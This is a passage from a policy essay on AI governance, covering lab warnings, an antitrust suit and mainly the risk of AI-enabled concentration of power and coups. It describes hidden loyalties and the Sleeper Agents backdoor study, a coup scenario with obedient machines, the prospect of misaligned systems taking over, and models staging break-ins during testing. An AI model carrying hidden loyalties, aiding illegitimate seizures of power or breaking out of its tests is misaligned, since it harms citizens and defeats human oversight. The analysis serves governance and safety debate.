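The leading companies have grown enormously, but without the licensing law that was supposed to protect them. The closest thing to licensing has been the US government's informal control in 2026 over releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that had given the warnings.

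Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Dario Amodei was debating in 2013 how to prevent a superintelligent AI from destroying humanity, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Experts outside the companies share the worry. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

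That is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but sincere people may still propose rules that suit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but argues that every part of his September 2026 plan for slowing AI would benefit Anthropic. One part would place outside evaluators inside each company, and Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have legal authority, while the evaluators would be poorly paid and would soon be applying for jobs at the company they were checking.

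Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had received such access, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto them. Most companies have not gone this far. However, the arrangement is voluntary and Anthropic could end it, which was Karpf's main point.

Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on who slows down. Suppose one company is six months ahead. If everyone works at half speed, its rivals need a year to reach where it is today, so the lead in time doubles. If only the leader stops, the lead is gone in six months. Amodei proposed that companies slow down together, which would protect a company in front but is also the only version that would reduce the pressure to race.

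### The antitrust suit

The same proposal led to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make a subscription worth less. They date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Amodei published his plan and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it.

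Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint, not to a company slowing down by itself. They trace this restraint to July, when senior staff at several labs signed a statement about the competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

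Much will depend on whether the four men agreed to anything, because American antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors. Endorsing someone's essay is not obviously an agreement. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, and the subscribers say they do not object to that. Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said that companies need not wait for one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

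The suit's claims are allegations, so they can't yet count as evidence that the warnings were a commercial scheme. The subscribers also don't say that the danger is invented. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to companies making the rules, and warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between them controlled its safety.

### Why a motive does not settle the question

Suppose someone thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and then hears a company warn about it. If the company would issue the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, the warning provides no evidence and the estimate should stay at 10%. If the company would issue it 90% of the time when the danger was real but only 30% of the time when it wasn't, the estimate should rise to 25%. A strong commercial motive brings the situation closer to the first case, so it is a reason to ignore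 the warning, but only in unusual circumstances a reason to believe that the danger isn't real.

Denials of the risks should be examined for self-interest, just as the warnings are. A company that sells open models has an interest in calling biological risks exaggerated, and campaigners on either side stand to win grants.

The motives behind a warning matter most when outsiders can't check the evidence, as when Amodei told senators in 2023 about a biological study whose details he would discuss only in private. They matter much less now that independent researchers have run laboratory trials and reported disappointing results as readily as alarming ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed break-ins by their own models, and those disclosures exposed the companies to investigation and did not obviously help sales.

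### Who felt shut out, and who worked together

Like the unions, some campaigners felt excluded. In a coalition letter published by Free press, an American media-reform group, campaigners who had faced harassment and even exile for their work wrote that they "remain marginalized" in consultations because they discuss "real and present danger and not science fiction". They resented former technology executives who had profited from the systems they built and then become activists. Many open-source developers were angry too, mainly about licensing and liability.

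This resentment hurt safety advocates, because unions and civil rights groups have members, lawyers and long experience of getting laws passed. Some of the resentment was avoidable, since the organisers could have invited the TUC to Bletchley without anyone saying less about pandemics.

The camps overlapped. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement against AI harms in 2023. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who also signed, cited her working group, which wanted urgent attention for both present harms and uncertain future ones. An article in TIME named measures that would help with both, such as independent audits, which had already uncovered bias in facial recognition and might also catch a system that evades human control.

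Some critics of extinction talk have since softened their position slightly. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously but still reject "superintelligence" as a way of framing them.

Cooperation has been closest on particular bills. The sponsors of SB 1047 included an economic justice group, Economic Security California Action, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Safety groups opposed the proposed ban because it threatened bills such as SB 53, while unions, civil rights groups and children's charities wanted to keep state protections against discrimination and deepfakes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove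 the measure.

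## Did the focus on outside attackers overlook the concentration of power?

The focus on outside attackers largely left out the people who own or command the most powerful AI. Several documents from 2023 mention concentrated power, but mostly as a problem of business competition or a side effect of regulation. They contain little about how to stop a company's leaders or a government from using AI to seize political power, and later laws have added little on this.

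### The attacker who already has the model

In the typical 2023 example, a terrorist or criminal gets dangerous help from a model that belongs to someone else. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* attributes misuse to "bad actors" and predicts that AI will lower the barriers for "less sophisticated threat actors". Filters, account checks and guarded weights are suited to stopping that kind of attacker. They do much less to restrain the model's owner, who can switch off the filters and already has the weights, or a state that can buy or demand an unfiltered version.

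The word "misuse" can cover people in power as well as outside attackers. A general who uses AI to overthrow a government is deliberately causing harm with it, just as a terrorist is. In May 2023, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that, judging by history, the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it.

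### How AI could make a coup easier

Anyone who wants to seize a country by force needs help from many people, who can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained in *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025) how AI might remove the need for their help.

AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler needs. Machines built only to follow their commander's orders wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd, the way human soldiers might.

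Someone could also build a hidden loyalty into an AI system, so that it behaved normally for its users and in tests but secretly served one person, such as the head of the company that trained it. If the company then used that system to build its successors, they might inherit the loyalty. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that a simple version of this is possible. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. However, inserting a flaw on cue is much easier than plotting on someone's behalf.

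Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest models. They could use these models for planning, hacking or weapons design while their opponents had only weaker ones, and perhaps didn't know that better ones existed.

Consider a president who has lost an election and wants to stay in office:

1. Years earlier, the army and the ministries adopt AI systems for ordinary reasons, such as saving money and keeping up with rival countries.
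2. The systems take orders from the top of the chain of command, and nobody has specified what they should do if an order is unlawful.
3. Before the election, the president's staff use a model that nobody else has to work out which officials would resist and how to get around them.
4. The president orders the army to close parliament. Some human officers refuse, but enough of the machines obey.
5. Civil servants go on strike. The AI systems keep the ministries running, so the strike has much less effect than it would have had before.

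Suppose the plan needs ten commanders, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If machines replace seven of them, only three people have to obey, and the chance rises to about 51%. Real commanders watch what the others do, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, but the president would still benefit if fewer people could refuse.

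The plan could fail if the designers had made the military systems refuse unlawful orders, or if the navy used systems from a different supplier. Armies also still depend on human soldiers. The argument is therefore a forecast, as the biological argument was in 2023. Because nobody can run a controlled trial of a coup, it is harder to test than the biological argument.

Preventing loss of control would not prevent a coup of this kind, because the president needs the AI to be perfectly obedient. But the two dangers are connected. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter granted that a successful coup would be some evidence that AI systems do what people tell them. But the commenter thought an attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

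### Howard's objection in 2023

Howard, who co-founded the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, had already argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting access to AI would itself concentrate power. The essay began as a review of the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues and responds mainly to it. Two of the paper's authors gave him early versions, and the published paper thanks him for feedback.

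Howard argued that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, that is impossible to misuse. A regulator who insists on guaranteed safety must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow service built on it, as ChatGPT was built on GPT-4. But people with the full model can retrain it, study its workings and use it to build better models. If AI becomes extremely powerful, Howard argued, these people will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them.

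That advantage would attract people who want power. Some would steal the weights or bribe someone to hand them over, and others would spend what it cost to train a leading model in 2023, about $100 million. Ambitious people would seek jobs at the companies with the models or at the agency issuing the licences, which Howard thought might become the most powerful group in the world.

Howard also doubted that governments could enforce the limits without intrusive surveillance. Video gamers own the same kind of chips that developers use to train AI, and could pool them over the internet. Yonadav Shavit, who co-wrote the white paper, had studied ways to monitor chips and wrote that policing people's personal computers would be ethically unacceptable.

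The argument considers two possible futures. If AI progress reaches a limit, strict rules for developers are unnecessary and at worst protect a few companies from competition. The rules would do the most damage in the future their supporters feared, where AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, because the gap between people with full access and people with restricted access could then destroy society.

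Howard wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI instead, and to hold people liable for the harm they do with it. He also wanted them to secure sensitive infrastructure, such as chemical laboratories, and to require disclosure when someone connects AI to it. He thought open models would make people safer because most people are not malicious, and many more experts could look for threats and ways to counter them.

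This was a serious objection. The part about insiders has held up well, but other parts are weaker. Howard predicted that a handful of companies would monopolise the full models, but also that the limits would fail because models are so easy to copy. He partly reconciled these predictions by imagining that companies, governments and criminals would all get the full models while ordinary people did not, but power spread across hundreds of organisations is a different danger from power held by one.

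He also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The break-ins of 2026 are a reason not to rely on this distinction between development and use, because they happened while developers were testing their models. He reassured readers that "we have time", citing two forecasters who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at below 1%. That forecast is much less reassuring now that a model has carried out most of a real espionage campaign.

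His argument that defenders will outnumber attackers works better for software than for pandemics. Suppose one person in a million would use a dangerous model to start a pandemic if they could. If 100 million people had the model, about 100 of them would try to start one, and the rest could not necessarily stop them all.

### Fewer outsiders, stronger insiders

Limits on access make misuse by outsiders harder, but they increase what insiders can do with the model because fewer people can match them.

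| Who has access | Misuse by outsiders | Misuse by insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, through open weights | Users can remove the safeguards | The developer has little advantage, unless it also has far more computing power |
| The public, through a filtered service | Filters block many attempts | The developer can use the model without filters |
| Many vetted organisations | Fewer people to check and monitor | Competitors and watchdogs have a comparable model |
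| Only the developer's staff | An attacker has to steal the model or recruit an insider | Nobody outside has a comparable model, or perhaps even knows about it |

This conflict became more practical once companies began holding back their strongest models. In a June 2026 Twitter thread quoted by Willison (2026), Howard accused Anthropic of using its top model for its own AI research while threatening to sabotage others who tried to do the same. He argued that a company that wants to slow AI down and has the best model should stop its own staff from using it. Howard preferred to open up such research to everyone, but his argument was a fair test of a company's sincerity. A developer whose model is too dangerous for outsiders should explain why its own use is safe.

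Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, made a related complaint about a decision that Anthropic had since reversed. He thought the leaders of the top AI companies were mostly thoughtful, but that "good intentions are not a governance system". He was troubled that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its to make. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warned of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on digital services that they can't inspect, adapt or control.

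However, open weights only partly address the concentration of power. A company with vast data centres can run millions of copies of a model, while a university may struggle to run one. Company insiders also keep their advantage if the companies publish only weaker models. Open release spreads power most when the open models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, but that is also when their misuse is most worrying.

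### Who mentioned power in 2023?

Howard wrote in a footnote that he had not seen the problem of unequal access mentioned or addressed anywhere. The published white paper briefly raised a similar problem near the end. Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing might centralise power in the licensed companies, and that narrow political interests or authoritarian regimes might abuse a government's control over AI. They suggested intervening against abuses of market dominance, supporting wide access to low-risk systems, and putting checks and balances on the regulator.

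These suggestions were sensible, but they addressed the side effects of regulation. A company's leaders could also use AI to seize power in a country with no AI regulation, and the white paper's list of dangerous capabilities included no such example. The May paper by Shevlane and colleagues came a little closer by listing "political strategy", the planning needed to gain and exercise political influence, among the abilities evaluators should look for.

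Governments mostly treated concentrated power as an economic problem. In his order, President Biden told agencies to promote competition and address concentrated control of key inputs. The UK government warned in its discussion paper that the leading companies might pull further ahead by using AI to speed up their own work. It expected concentrated markets to reduce competition and consumers' choice, and connected that loss of choice to surveillance, manipulation and "an erosion of democratic norms". This one sentence contained the clearest link between company power and democracy in any of the official texts.

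*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) names intentional misuse and problems of control, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but does not mention concentrated power. CSIS did list concentrated power among the societal risks of AI in its account of the summit.

In February 2024 a committee of the UK House of Lords (2024) complained that the government had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high‑stakes AI safety". It called for urgent attention to concentrated market power and regulatory capture. The committee also wanted more support for commercial opportunities, so its criticism was more about the economy than about coups.

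### The group on whom states could agree

Governments at the Bletchley talks had a good diplomatic reason to concentrate on terrorists and criminals, because these were much easier to agree about than one another's conduct. CSIS discussed hacking and also pointed to signs that China was using AI in disinformation campaigns aimed at the United States.

A statement about rulers using AI against their own citizens would have been even harder to agree on, because the signatories included China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A declaration these countries would sign was worth having, and there was no benefit in refusing to discuss pandemics until everyone agreed about state surveillance.

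This explains the declaration much better than the other documents. Anderljung and colleagues did not need China's signature for a white paper, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not need it for their own policies. They could have described a corrupt executive or an abusive government as easily as a terrorist. Researchers could also have developed tests for hidden loyalties in AI models, which would be useful to any government that buys AI from a company it doesn't fully trust.

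### What later rules cover

Later rules on frontier AI have kept much of the original focus. The EU's 2025 code of practice does not include concentration of power among the four risks that companies must always assess. The AI Act bans some practices by both governments and companies, such as harmful social scoring, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 also omits concentration of power, and it excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

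Anthropic addressed the problem more directly in January 2026, in the constitution it uses to train Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Such refusals are meant to preserve the obstacle that Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove. But Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, which applies only to its general-access models, so some specialised models may follow different rules. Outsiders would also need a way to check that the training had worked.

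### When the feared user was the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about a government's use of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might let an adversary spy on or sabotage government systems.

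Amodei explained the company's position in a public statement that February. He objected to surveillance because the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because existing models were not reliable enough, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. Only the surveillance objection was chiefly about state power, although both limits would keep more people involved in decisions that a would-be dictator might prefer to automate.

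The Pentagon argued that it should be free to use the technology for any lawful purpose, and that a private supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do. This argument has some force, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a commander can't easily plan around a tool whose maker might object in the middle of an operation. Anyone who worries that companies have too much power should be uneasy about one setting military policy through its terms of service.

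In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

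The government worried that a supplier might change how a military system behaves, which is similar to a hidden loyalty. Anthropic worried about what an obedient system would do for the state. Both concerns are reasonable, and neither involves a terrorist or a criminal.

"Any lawful purpose" is a weak protection against surveillance if the law does not yet address what AI can do. A contract with one company is also weak, because the government can buy from a less scrupulous competitor. Legislation would be better than either, since it would bind every supplier and could remain in force after a change of management.

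### How to limit both kinds of misuse

Some measures, most clearly DNA screening, make biological misuse harder without giving AI companies any more power. Howard argued similarly in 2023 that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but much smaller than restricting the world's computers.

Outside audits could address the dangers from both outside attackers and insiders if the auditors examined the company as well as the model. They would test the filters and the security of the weights against outside attackers. To guard against insiders, they would look for hidden loyalties in the model and check who can alter it, who can use it without safeguards, and whether the company keeps records that its own executives cannot delete. But nobody yet has a reliable method for finding a well-hidden loyalty. Auditors would also need legal protection from dismissal, which a voluntary arrangement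 like Anthropic's with METR doesn't give them.

Wide but vetted access would mean giving strong models to many independent organisations, such as universities, security companies, courts and legislatures, before releasing them to everyone. More people could then spot abuses and defend against them, while terrorists would still find it hard to get the models. How well this works depends largely on who does the vetting. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview itself, and under the 2026 order, officials and developers select the trusted partners together. A developer or president planning to seize power would be unlikely to choose partners who might resist. An independent body should therefore set the criteria, and critics and political opponents should be able to qualify.

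Governments also need rules for their own use of AI. Legislators could require military and police AI systems to refuse clearly unlawful orders, keep records for courts and parliament, and get approval from more than one official before taking the most serious actions. They could also require the armed forces to buy from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems would not affect all of them. These rules would be harder to write than a ban on helping terrorists, because an AI system may not be able to tell whether an order is lawful, and a system that refuses too readily could fail in a real emergency. The rules would also have to be in place before AI systems replace the people who can now refuse unlawful orders.
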